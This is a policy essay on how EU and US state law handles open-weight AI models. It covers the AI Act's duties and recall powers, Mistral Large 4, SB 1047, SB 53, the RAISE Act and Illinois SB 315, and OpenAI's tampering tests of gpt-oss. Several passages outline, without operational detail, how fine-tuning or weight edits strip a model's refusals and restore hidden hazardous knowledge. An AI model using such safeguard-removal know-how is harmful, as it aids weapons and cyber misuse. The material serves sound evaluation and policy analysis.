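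The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A signatory first writes down how it will judge risk and how much it will accept. For each model, it then identifies the risks, runs evaluations, adds safeguards and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the signatory must not release the model as planned. The signatory also gives the AI Office a report on the model around the time of release.

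The chapter requires safeguards to withstand adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks, and to suit the way the developer distributes the model. Training a model to refuse harmful requests may therefore be adequate when people use it through a monitored service but inadequate when they can download it, because a stranger can remove the refusals with an afternoon of fine-tuning. The chapter's examples of safeguards include filtering the training data and opening access in stages, with the weights kept private at first. It does not ban open release or specify how long a safeguard must withstand retraining. The developer decides how long is enough, and the AI Office can challenge that decision.

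The Lyon company can do all of this while it has the only copy of the model. Once the weights are public, its ability to meet each duty changes.

The provider of an open-weight model can still evaluate it. So can everybody else, which is an advantage of openness, and outsiders' evaluations may even be better than the provider's. The provider cannot read the logs when others run the model on their own computers, but it can monitor use in the ways the chapter suggests, by collecting feedback, paying people who find flaws, running a reporting channel, and searching public forums and code repositories for signs of abuse.

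Incident reporting also depends on what the developer can find out. The Code sets deadlines of two to fifteen days, depending on the harm, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved. If attackers use a private copy to break into a hospital's network, the developer may hear about the attack but never learn which model they used. It could then report nothing without breaking any rule.

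Mitigation after release is limited to publishing a corrected version, which people may decline to install.

Under the Code, a signatory's cybersecurity duty for a model's weights ends when it publishes them, since anyone can then download them, or when it securely deletes them. The Code also exempts a model from the security commitment entirely if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights are publicly downloadable. The reasoning is that a thief would gain nothing by stealing the weaker model.

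That reasoning works when one model is better at everything, but a model that is worse on average may still be better at finding software flaws. The comparison also leaves out safeguards. Developers often keep internal versions that refuse very little, and a thief might prefer one of these to a stronger public model whose safeguards take effort to remove. The exemption also means that if a developer anywhere in the world publishes a very strong model, every signatory with a weaker closed model can drop the security commitment. Article 55 still requires "adequate" protection, so the Commission could object, even though the code it approved allows this. The exemption covers only security, so a weaker model with systemic risk still needs evaluation and safeguards.

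### The one-third rule

After release, other people determine much of what happens to the model. The Act was not meant to turn every small company that fine-tunes a model into a regulated developer. The Commission's guidelines therefore count a modifier as a provider of a general-purpose model only if the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. Even then, the Commission requires the modifier to document only the changes and the new training data.

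Training the Lyon model took 6 × 10^25 FLOP, so the one-third threshold is 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A modifier that spends 6 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.1 per cent of the original amount, uses 1/333 of the threshold. This is still a large project. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token (a token is a word or piece of a word). If the Lyon model uses 50 billion parameters for each token, 6 × 10^22 FLOP is enough for further training on 200 billion tokens.

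Removing safeguards takes far less compute than the rule's threshold. Retraining the model on 10 million tokens of harmful questions with helpful answers, about as much text as a hundred novels, takes 3 × 10^18 FLOP. The rule would apply only if the modifier used almost seven million times as much compute. People can also suppress refusals by editing the weights directly, with hardly any training.

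Modifiers often do not know how much computing the original took. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* found that the developers of several models had disclosed too little for a direct estimate. For modifiers who can neither find nor estimate the figure, the guidelines provide a fallback cutoff of a third of the relevant legal threshold. If the original has systemic risk, the cutoff is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

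Oddly, a modifier who uses 6 × 10^22 FLOP on an ordinary model of unknown origin is at nearly twice the threshold and has to document the work. The same amount of compute used on one of the most capable models in the world is less than a fiftieth of the threshold, so the modifier has no obligations as a model provider. The rule measures how much of the resulting model is the modifier's own work. That is a sensible way to decide who should write the documentation, but it is a bad measure of danger, because removing a safeguard adds almost nothing to the model.

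The gap is partial. A modifier that builds an application has any duties the Act attaches to that application, and criminal law still applies to everyone. If a developer clearly excludes the EU from its distribution, a company that brings the model into the EU inside its own product counts as the provider under the guidelines. But a person who removes the Lyon model's refusals and uploads the result to a public platform, without building an application, has no duties under the Act's rules for models.

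*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) compares ways of dealing with modifiers. Lawmakers could place duties on them directly, but modifiers are numerous and varied, so broad duties would be hard to enforce and would burden many harmless projects. Lawmakers could instead require the original developer to reduce the risks of modification, for example by restricting which changes customers can make. They could also rely on other tools, such as clearer liability rules or voluntary guidance. Williams and colleagues expect that duties on the original developer will be necessary, and that duties on modifiers may also be warranted where modifiers can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

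Restricting modifications works well when customers fine-tune a model on the developer's servers, because the developer can inspect the training examples and refuse. The developer can't do this once the weights are public, so before release it can only make the model harder to modify, leave dangerous knowledge out of it, or decide not to publish it. Experiments on how long the first two measures last have had mixed results so far. Liability is also of limited use, for the same reasons as any penalty imposed after a catastrophe, and because an anonymous uploader may be impossible to find.

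A narrower duty on modifiers seems workable. It could cover anyone who publishes a version of a systemic-risk model after deliberately removing its safeguards, however little computing this took. It would not apply to the many companies that fine-tune models for customer service, or to private tampering, which nobody could police anyway. It would burden security researchers and others with a good reason to share such versions, so it would need an exception for them, perhaps through restricted access. Platforms could then point to a legal rule when they took a file down. This would make such versions harder for unskilled users to get, but it would not stop a capable group from removing the safeguards itself.

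### Recall once copies exist

On 11 September 2026, a journalist asked the Commission about recent incidents with OpenAI's agents. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier answered that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). OpenAI runs its most advanced models on servers that it controls or licenses, so if the Commission ordered a recall, the company could end access for European customers the same day.

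Article 93, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 93* page, allows the Commission to ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54. The Commission may also ask for mitigation measures if its own evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk". It may also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The AI Office can hold a structured dialogue with the provider before making a request. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

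The Act borrowed the terms "withdrawal" and "recall" from product safety law and defines them for AI systems. Withdrawal aims to stop a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, while recall aims to get it back from users or disable it. A manufacturer can recall a toaster because an owner who sends it back no longer has it, but a person who "returns" a set of weights can keep a copy.

For the Lyon model, then, withdrawal has some effect and recall has very little. The company can delete the files from its own page and ask hosting platforms to do the same. Cloud companies that offer the model would probably stop, as would most businesses that use it, because of legal concerns and concerns about their customers. This would end nearly all lawful use in Europe and some misuse by people who would give up if they couldn't find the model on a well-known site. Anyone who had already saved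 the weights could still use them and upload them elsewhere. Article 93 is addressed to providers, and someone who re-uploads the files or publishes a lightly altered version is usually not a provider.

Restricting a model would be most effective before its weights are published, and after that, the sooner the better, because the number of copies grows over time. A model counts as being on the EU market from its first availability, including through an API, so if the Lyon company opens a monitored service first, the Commission can in principle ask it to leave the weights unpublished. But a company may leave only a few weeks between opening the service and publishing the weights, and in that time the Commission would have to evaluate the model and be confident enough of its findings to defend them in court. The early notice that Article 52 requires is supposed to help, since officials can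 begin asking questions during training.

### The first months of enforcement

The duties for model developers have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. A developer that put a model on the EU market before August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply. This extension covers Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta published it in July 2024, so people will have had copies for three years when the extension ends.

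The AI Office first used its powers within a month of gaining them. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates its first formal requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mondaq describes two sets of requests, the first on safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring of models already on the market. The Commission did not name the recipients of this set, but its Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The second set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content and had not taken part in informal talks on compliance.

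In October the Commission was reviewing how more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones, had replied to requests for information, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Arab48 says the replies concerned safety and security, but Mondaq links the figure to copyright and training data. Mondaq's account is more detailed, and if it is right, the broadest early action was about copyright rather than catastrophic risk. A request for information does not mean a company has broken the law. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself.

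That step is easier with an open-weight model, because officials can download and test it without the developer's help. The question about monitoring is harder for an open-weight developer to answer well. A company with a closed service can describe its logs and the accounts it has shut down, while the Lyon company can only describe what it learns from public sources and from people who write to it.

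Companies that build on a model can also start an investigation. Since 31 July 2026, the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) has let them report suspected breaches of Articles 53 to 55. They have reason to report poor documentation, but they are less likely to notice that a developer skipped a test for weapons knowledge.

### Mistral Large 4

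The French developer Mistral, whose chief executive had protested in 2023 against regulating models at all, released its largest model under these rules. It opened a preview of Mistral Large 4 through its API on 6 October 2026 and planned to publish the weights on 27 October. News.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports that it published them on Hugging Face on 29 October, two days late. The model has about a trillion parameters, of which roughly 50 billion are active at each step. It needs about eight data-centre processors to run, though a compressed version needs fewer.

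Mistral's documents do not show whether Large 4 has systemic risk under the Act, according to News.at. The launch coverage includes no figure from Mistral for the training computation, but the hardware allows a rough estimate. Mistral trained the model on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell processors, according to The Tribune's *Mistral launches 1-trillion-parameter Large 4 model, plans open-weight release by month-end*, and Clubic's *Avec Mistral Large 4, l'IA française ose défier GPT-6 Astra* puts the duration at two months. To reach the threshold of 10^25 FLOP in sixty days, each processor would have to average about 5 × 10^14 operations a second, around a fifth of the chip's rated speed for the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Well-run projects often average a higher fraction of the rated speed, which suggests that Large 4 crossed the threshold.

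An estimate from the training data is less conclusive. At six operations per active parameter per token, a model with 50 billion active parameters reaches 10^25 FLOP after about 33 trillion tokens. Other developers of open models have reported using both more and fewer tokens than that. The public summary of training content would not help much, because the size ranges on the form are too broad. Mistral AI ticked the highest available box for text, "more than 10 trillions tokens", in its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for a much smaller model, Ministral 3 8B. Large 4 would be well below the threshold with 15 trillion tokens and above it with 40 trillion, but the same box covers both amounts.

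So an outsider cannot tell from public information whether the Act's safety duties apply to the most capable open-weight model made in Europe. Mistral and the Commission may well know, since a developer has to notify the Commission but not the public. But hospitals and banks that download the weights would benefit from knowing whether the developer had to test for systemic risks.

The open-source exemption probably does not apply to Large 4. Its licence allows retraining and commercial use, but offering the model to others as a service requires a separate commercial licence from Mistral. This is hard to reconcile with the exemption's condition that a licence allow use and distribution without monetisation. Without the exemption, Mistral would have to provide full documentation whether or not the model is classified as having systemic risk, and the 10^25 threshold would decide only whether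 Article 55 applies.

Mistral has signed the Code of Practice, and its release of Mistral Large 4 resembled the staged access that the Code describes. During the preview, Mistral monitored use and automatically blocked malicious requests, particularly those about cyberattacks. Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* reports that a private API let security companies and state authorities examine the model's cyber abilities more thoroughly. Mistral kept training the model during the preview and expected the published version to be better, so the early testers were examining a somewhat weaker model than the one people later downloaded. Their findings are still useful, but a developer that does this should repeat the dangerous-capability tests on the final weights before publishing them.

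Mistral acknowledges that the model could make real attacks easier and reports that it refuses 96.6 per cent of malicious cyber requests, the highest rate measured among open models. The figure is Mistral's own. If it is accurate, about 34 of every 1,000 such requests succeed without any tampering. It does not measure how many would succeed after an hour of fine-tuning, the kind of attack the Code refers to.

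Large 4 also shows that the Code's security exemption is hard to apply. On a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the preview scored 38, and Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* lists at least five Chinese open models above it, led by Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro with 46. By that measure Large 4 was inferior to a downloadable model, and Mistral could have claimed the exemption for the three weeks in which the weights were still private. But Large 4 scored 82 per cent to MiMo's 79 on a test of reproducing and patching a real software vulnerability, while MiMo scored higher on the broader cyber index, 56 to 50. Whether Large 4 is "inferior" therefore depends on the test, and the general index is the wrong test for a cyber risk. The answer made little difference in October, since Mistral was about to publish the weights anyway.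 It matters more for the specialised variant with fewer restrictions that Mistral offers to selected partners and has not published.

Pierre Stock, a vice-president at Mistral, told Journal du Net that open weights guarantee that nobody can ever cut off access to the model, because copies will be all over the internet. He meant this as a promise to customers. Mistral says some of them had little or no access to closed models and so could not use them to defend themselves. For the same reason, a request from the Commission under Article 93 could not cut off access either. Mistral has some influence over companies that host Large 4 as a service, because under the licence they need its permission, which it could withdraw if the Commission asked. People who run the model on their own machines don't need that permission.

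## From California's vetoed bill to state laws on frontier developers

The AI Act largely leaves developers to decide whether a model is too dangerous to publish. In August 2024, California's legislature passed Senator Scott Wiener's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which would have set a legal standard for that decision and let the state's attorney general sue developers who fell short of it. The bill applied only to very large models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws for developers of such models, but none sets that standard.

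### What SB 1047 required

SB 1047 would have covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and cost more than $100 million at the market price of cloud computing. Because a model had to meet both conditions, falling prices would gradually have exempted models above the computing threshold. For example, if 10^26 operations came to cost $60 million, the bill would no longer have covered a model trained with slightly more than that. A state agency could have changed the computing threshold from 2027, but the dollar figure could change only with inflation.

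Suppose a company in San Diego plans to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, at a cost of $280 million, and publish the weights. Before training started, SB 1047 would have required the company to protect the model against theft, build the means to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol that included tests for "critical harm". The bill defined this as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The definition also covered harm on that scale from crimes that a model committed with little human oversight, and other harms of similar gravity. The tests would have had to account for changes people might later make to the model, such as removing its safeguards.

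Before release, the company would have to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It would also have to take reasonable care to add safeguards. If there was still an "unreasonable risk" that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable such a harm, the company could not release the model. An outside auditor would check the company's compliance every year from 2026, and a senior officer would sign an annual statement about it.

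### Altered copies and the shutdown duty

Under California's vetoed bill, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have counted as a developer, with all of a developer's duties. California's compute threshold was fixed, while the EU's is one-third of the original model's training compute. For the San Diego model, the EU threshold would be about 6.7 × 10^25 operations, more than twice California's.

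The original developer was apparently meant to stay responsible for smaller modifications. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz interprets the bill this way in his *Guide to SB 1047*, where he says a fine-tuned version remains a derivative until the computing used on it reaches the threshold. But the definition of a derivative includes fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Taken literally, a copy fine-tuned for $15 million could be a derivative but one fine-tuned for $50 was not, and the person who spent the $50 was not a developer either.

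This was probably a drafting mistake that a court might have corrected, since the bill required courts to interpret it liberally. The mistake also mattered less than it seems, because the ban on release applied to the original model too. If the San Diego company publishes a model that anyone can modify in an afternoon to give advice on weapons, the published model has arguably "materially enabled" whatever the altered copy does. The company would also have had to test the effects of cheap fine-tuning, because the bill's definition of a post-training modification had no minimum cost.

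The shutdown duty was much narrower, because a "full shutdown" meant stopping the training, the model and its derivatives only where the developer controlled them. Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) likewise described it as a duty to be able to turn off models that companies directly control. The San Diego company therefore needed a way to switch off its own servers, but not copies on other people's computers. A duty to stop those copies would have made open release impossible.

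The vetoed bill would also have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to identify any customer using enough computing to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down the machines. Somebody running an altered copy of a model on a few rented processors would have used far less computing than that.

### Could a developer answer for strangers?

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill because they feared it would hamper innovation, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Critics who cared about open weights argued that a developer cannot be responsible for how strangers use its model. Supporters replied that the bill required only reasonable care before release.

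The critics were right that the developer had to consider what strangers might do with its model. The bill limited the shutdown and incident-reporting duties to derivatives that the developer controlled, but it did not limit the duty to add safeguards or the ban on release in this way. It also voided any term in a licence or other contract that shifted liability to users in exchange for access to the model.

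SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care, which in negligence law means doing what a careful person would have done with the knowledge available at the time. Developers would therefore not have been liable for everything that happened after release. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered how good its protocol was, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with similar developers' protocols, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

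Suppose two companies publish equally capable models and attackers later misuse both. The first company has a good defence because it had biologists test retrained copies of its model, which gave them little help, and the attackers succeeded with a technique invented a year later. The second does not, because it checked only that the original model refused dangerous requests. The attorney general could seek fines only if a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

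SB 1047 is harder for supporters to defend when a company's tests show that a retrained copy of its model gives novices serious help with a weapon. The company might reasonably have offered this model through a monitored service, but it could not have published the weights without first removing the dangerous ability. The bill would in effect have banned open release of such a model, while a competitor could still have sold access to an equally capable closed one. This difference in treatment is fair only if the controls on the closed service work well enough to reduce the risk.

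The vague standard was also a problem for open-weight developers. The bill set no numerical threshold for unreasonable risk, and after an attack that killed thousands, a jury might easily have concluded that the risk had been unreasonable from the start. Open-weight developers could not correct a model after release, so they would have had to get the decision right at release. Cautious lawyers might therefore have advised against publishing some models that were safe. State guidance due by 2027 might have made the standard clearer.

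SB 1047 also partly addressed the problem of the baseline for marginal risk. It excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources other than a covered model, so two developers could not each escape responsibility simply by pointing to the other's covered model. If a rival had already published a covered model that gave the same dangerous advice, the San Diego company could not use this exclusion, though it could still argue that its own release had not materially contributed to the harm.

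### Newsom's reasons

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that by regulating only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might become equally or more dangerous. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system "is deployed in high-risk environments", makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data, and for applying strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. He did not mention open weights.

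These objections support different changes. The objection about small models is a reason to cover more developers. It applies to any fixed computing threshold, because training methods improve and a later, smaller model can match an earlier, larger one. A threshold is still useful for choosing which models to examine, provided someone updates it.

Newsom's point about deployment is a version of the case for regulating uses. It has the same weakness for the harms that SB 1047 addressed, because an attacker working at home is not in a "high-risk environment". As for basic functions, the bill put duties on the developer and none on a company that only used the San Diego model to sort photographs.

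Newsom agreed with Wiener, the bill's author, that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and he accepted that the state might need its own rules if Congress did not act. But he wanted those rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. He recruited outside experts, and exactly one year after the veto he signed a second bill by Wiener that cited their work. The new bill used the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the first.

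### What SB 53 kept and dropped

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers to plan, publish and report. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of how much the training costs. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

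Large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess catastrophic risks, reduce them and decide whether to release a model. Any frontier developer that releases a model must publish basic facts about it, such as its intended uses. Large developers must also summarise their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. Frontier developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. If they discover an imminent danger to life, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

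The law kept SB 1047's whistleblower protections but dropped its ban on releases that pose an unreasonable risk, its shutdown requirement, and its rules on derivatives and computing clusters. It also doesn't require audits, although an earlier draft would have required them from 2030, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own safety framework but barely controls what the framework contains. If the framework allowed the developer to publish weights after checking only that the model refused dangerous requests, the developer could probably comply by running only that check before publishing. It could not mislead the public about the risk, and outsiders could criticise the framework. Ordinary negligence law also still applies, so victims of an attack could argue in court that the developer had been careless,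 but without the detailed standard that SB 1047 would have provided.

The fines are small. California can fine a company at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. Under SB 1047, the San Diego company could have faced up to $28 million for a first violation and $84 million for a later one.

SB 53 neither exempts open-weight models nor gives them extra duties. The law's definition of deploying a model includes making it available for others to modify or copy, so a company has the same reporting duties whether it publishes the weights or opens an API. Sharing a model with others mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment, so developers can more easily consult outside testers before release. The framework has to cover security only for unreleased weights, much as the security duty in the EU's Code of Practice ends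 when the weights are published.

SB 53 has no rule on derivatives, but a developer still has reason to consider them. The law defines catastrophic risk as any "foreseeable and material risk" that deploying a model will materially contribute to large-scale harm. People routinely retrain published models, so a developer could hardly call it unforeseeable that someone would remove a model's refusals.

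SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out an important kind of misuse. SB 1047 counted cyberattacks on critical infrastructure for which a model gave precise instructions. SB 53 counts a cyberattack only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Read literally, this excludes attacks by a hacker who directs an altered open-weight model step by step, however much damage results. The harm must also come from a single incident, whereas SB 1047 expressly counted a series of attacks. Forty attacks on hospitals that each caused $50 million of damage would total $2 billion but would not meet SB 53's threshold of $1 billion for one incident.

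### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. An earlier text from the New York State Senate treated derivatives much as SB 1047 did, requiring developers to test whether others could dangerously modify the model or combine it with other software. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to replace the whole text with California's law or veto it. She and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, then agreed on a compromise that took much of its text from SB 53, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 and the amendments in March 2026. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

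According to Hochul's approval memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a developer's incident report may describe the limits of the developer's knowledge when an unaffiliated third party has modified the model. This is a sensible allowance for open-weight developers. The amended Act does not apply to companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The Act also gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, which might allow New York to address open weights further without passing another law.

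Illinois's SB 315 passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Its definitions and main duties follow California's, but it shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours and brings back independent audits, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. From 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor may see the unredacted documents, and the developer must publish the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

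The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, including whether it followed its own framework. An audit could expose a company that falsely claimed to have tested retrained copies of its model. But if the framework never required such tests, the company could pass the audit and publish a model whose refusals anyone could remove in an afternoon.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
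|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Heavier duties | None; one set for all covered developers | Revenue over $500 million | Revenue over $500 million | Revenue over $500 million |
| Harm threshold | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage | As in California | As in California |
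| Decision to release | No release with an unreasonable risk | Large developers follow their own framework | As in California | As in California, from 2028 |
| Independent audit | Yearly from 2026 | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Copies that others alter | Developer must take reasonable care before release | No specific rule | Reports may state limits of knowledge | No specific rule |
| Maximum fine | 10 per cent of the cost of training compute, then 30 per cent | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

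### Federal pre-emption

Congress can override state laws on AI, and the White House has tried to discourage them. The RAISE Act came shortly after an executive order aimed at such laws, and Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned that the Justice Department might challenge the Act. An executive order cannot by itself repeal a state statute, so a challenge would have to succeed in court. Illinois passed its law about half a year after the order, which suggests the threat did not stop states from legislating.

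California and Illinois have also prepared for a federal standard. California may let developers meet its incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent or stricter federal standard. Illinois allows a similar substitution for its whole Act, but only if the federal standard also requires equivalent independent audits. A weaker federal standard would therefore not replace the Illinois law unless Congress expressly overrode it. None of these state laws determines whether Americans may download foreign open-weight models, a question now disputed separately in Washington.

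### Duties on the company

The revenue threshold in the state laws reflects a third approach, which places duties on companies rather than on models or uses. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for it in their 2025 paper on entity-based regulation for the Carnegie Endowment. They would decide which companies to regulate based on traits of the company itself, such as its spending on AI research and development.

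Company-level rules suit risks that arise inside a company, such as the theft of unreleased weights or damage that an unreleased model causes while employees use it. A law that applies only once a model is released misses both. SB 53 partly covers them by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. Company-level rules also prevent a large developer from avoiding oversight by training several models just below a computing threshold, and they spare universities and small firms that could not afford a compliance department.

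The state laws adopt only half of this idea. They cover a company only if it crosses the computing threshold for a model, and its revenue then determines how many duties it has. Revenue is also a poorer measure than spending. A start-up that has raised $3 billion from investors and sells nothing could train one of the world's most capable models without counting as large. In California it would have to publish basic facts about the model and report incidents, but it would not need a safety framework. SB 53's civil penalty section covers only large frontier developers, so the state could not use it to fine the start-up even for failing to report an incident.

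A small developer with an efficient model may not be covered at all. In SB 53's findings, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that the state may need further legislation. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions, but the legislature would have to make any changes.

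The thresholds already exclude important open-weight models. The company in Lyon that used 6 × 10^25 operations would have extensive duties in the EU but none under the three state laws. Mistral Large 4 is almost certainly outside those laws too, because reaching 10^26 operations in two months would have required Mistral's processors to run at about twice their rated 16-bit speed.

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the laws apply to any foreign developer whose models are large enough and accessible to users in the three states. Because affiliates' revenue counts, a phone manufacturer such as Xiaomi could easily qualify as a large developer once one of its models crossed the computing threshold. Enforcing the laws against foreign developers is harder. A company that sells access to a closed model could lose its American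 customers, but one that gives away its weights may have no American staff, assets or income. It could ignore a $1 million fine, and people could still download the model.

Company-level rules also don't cover someone who spends $50 modifying a model. Under SB 53, a modifier becomes a frontier developer only if it has used more than 10^26 operations itself, so even a company that used 4 × 10^25 operations to retrain someone else's model would not qualify. SB 1047 would have covered that company if the original was a covered model. Raising the fines or lowering the revenue threshold would not change this, because the modifier's size has little to do with the danger. For altered copies, the three laws therefore depend on what the original developer chose to test and whether it was willing to keep the weights private if the tests went badly.

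## OpenAI's worst-case testing before it released gpt-oss

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, a text-only reasoning model that fits on a single data-centre processor. Before the release, OpenAI researchers trained a private copy to stop refusing requests, tried to make it as useful as possible to an attacker, and then tested the result.

The European and American laws would probably not have required this test, even if all of them had been in force. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 processors. If every chip had run at its full rated speed, about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, the total would have been 7.6 × 10^24 operations. That is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk and less than a tenth of the threshold in the state laws.

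### The most restrained version

Testing a model in the form planned for release shows how it behaves for people who leave it unaltered. On one set of long questions about the stages of making a biological weapon, the released gpt-oss scored about zero because it refused to answer, so the score did not measure the model's knowledge. The retrained copy scored above 20 per cent, OpenAI's rough estimate for human experts.

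Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, measured how misleading tests that use only prompts can be. They took a small Llama 3 model that correctly answered 70 per cent of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, and tried eight methods of erasing this knowledge. The method with the best overall results lowered the score to 26 per cent, about what guessing would achieve. The best of five attacks that used only prompts raised it to 28 per cent, so a tester limited to prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The best of six attacks that changed the model's weights or internal activity raised it to 66 per cent. One other method held the score to 36 per cent against these attacks, but the resulting model struggled to write fluently.

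Che and colleagues point out that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst behaviour possible. Tampering tests raise this bound, but they can't guarantee that the model will do nothing worse. They are also useful for closed models, because in Che and colleagues' experiments the success of fine-tuning attacks gave a cautious estimate of how well unfamiliar prompt attacks would work.

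Removing a model's safeguards increases its dangerous capability more when the model is larger. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion parameters. They calculated each model's "effective dangerous capability" by multiplying its accuracy on questions about dangerous subjects by the share of harmful requests it complied with. The safety gap is how much removing the safeguards increases this product.

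Suppose a small model has an accuracy of 30 per cent and a large one 80 per cent, and tampering raises each model's compliance with harmful requests from 10 to 95 per cent. The product of accuracy and compliance rises from 3 to 28.5 per cent for the small model and from 8 to 76 per cent for the large one. Both models refuse equally often, but the large model's refusals withheld much more knowledge. The measure is crude because the accuracy comes from four-way multiple-choice questions. A model that only guessed would be right a quarter of the time and would still show a rise of about 21 points in this example, so the trend with size is more informative than any single value.

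### The attacker OpenAI had in mind

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how OpenAI built its altered copies using a method they call malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could not train a comparable model from scratch but could train a published one much further.

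The researchers took the role of this attacker, using OpenAI's own training methods. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without noticeably harming its general abilities. They then trained one copy to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement, the third area that OpenAI tracks for severe risks, because the model was far from a dangerous level there and a little extra training was unlikely to change that.

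OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, rates a model's biological capability "High" if the model gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they already have, in creating a known biological threat. The month before it released gpt-oss, OpenAI had treated its closed product ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. It had judged its closed model o3 to be below High, so it used o3 as the main comparison. If the altered gpt-oss performed worse than o3, it was presumably below High too.

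Wallace and colleagues also compared the biology copy with the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. They gave marginal risk more weight than in earlier OpenAI releases because OpenAI could not correct gpt-oss after release.

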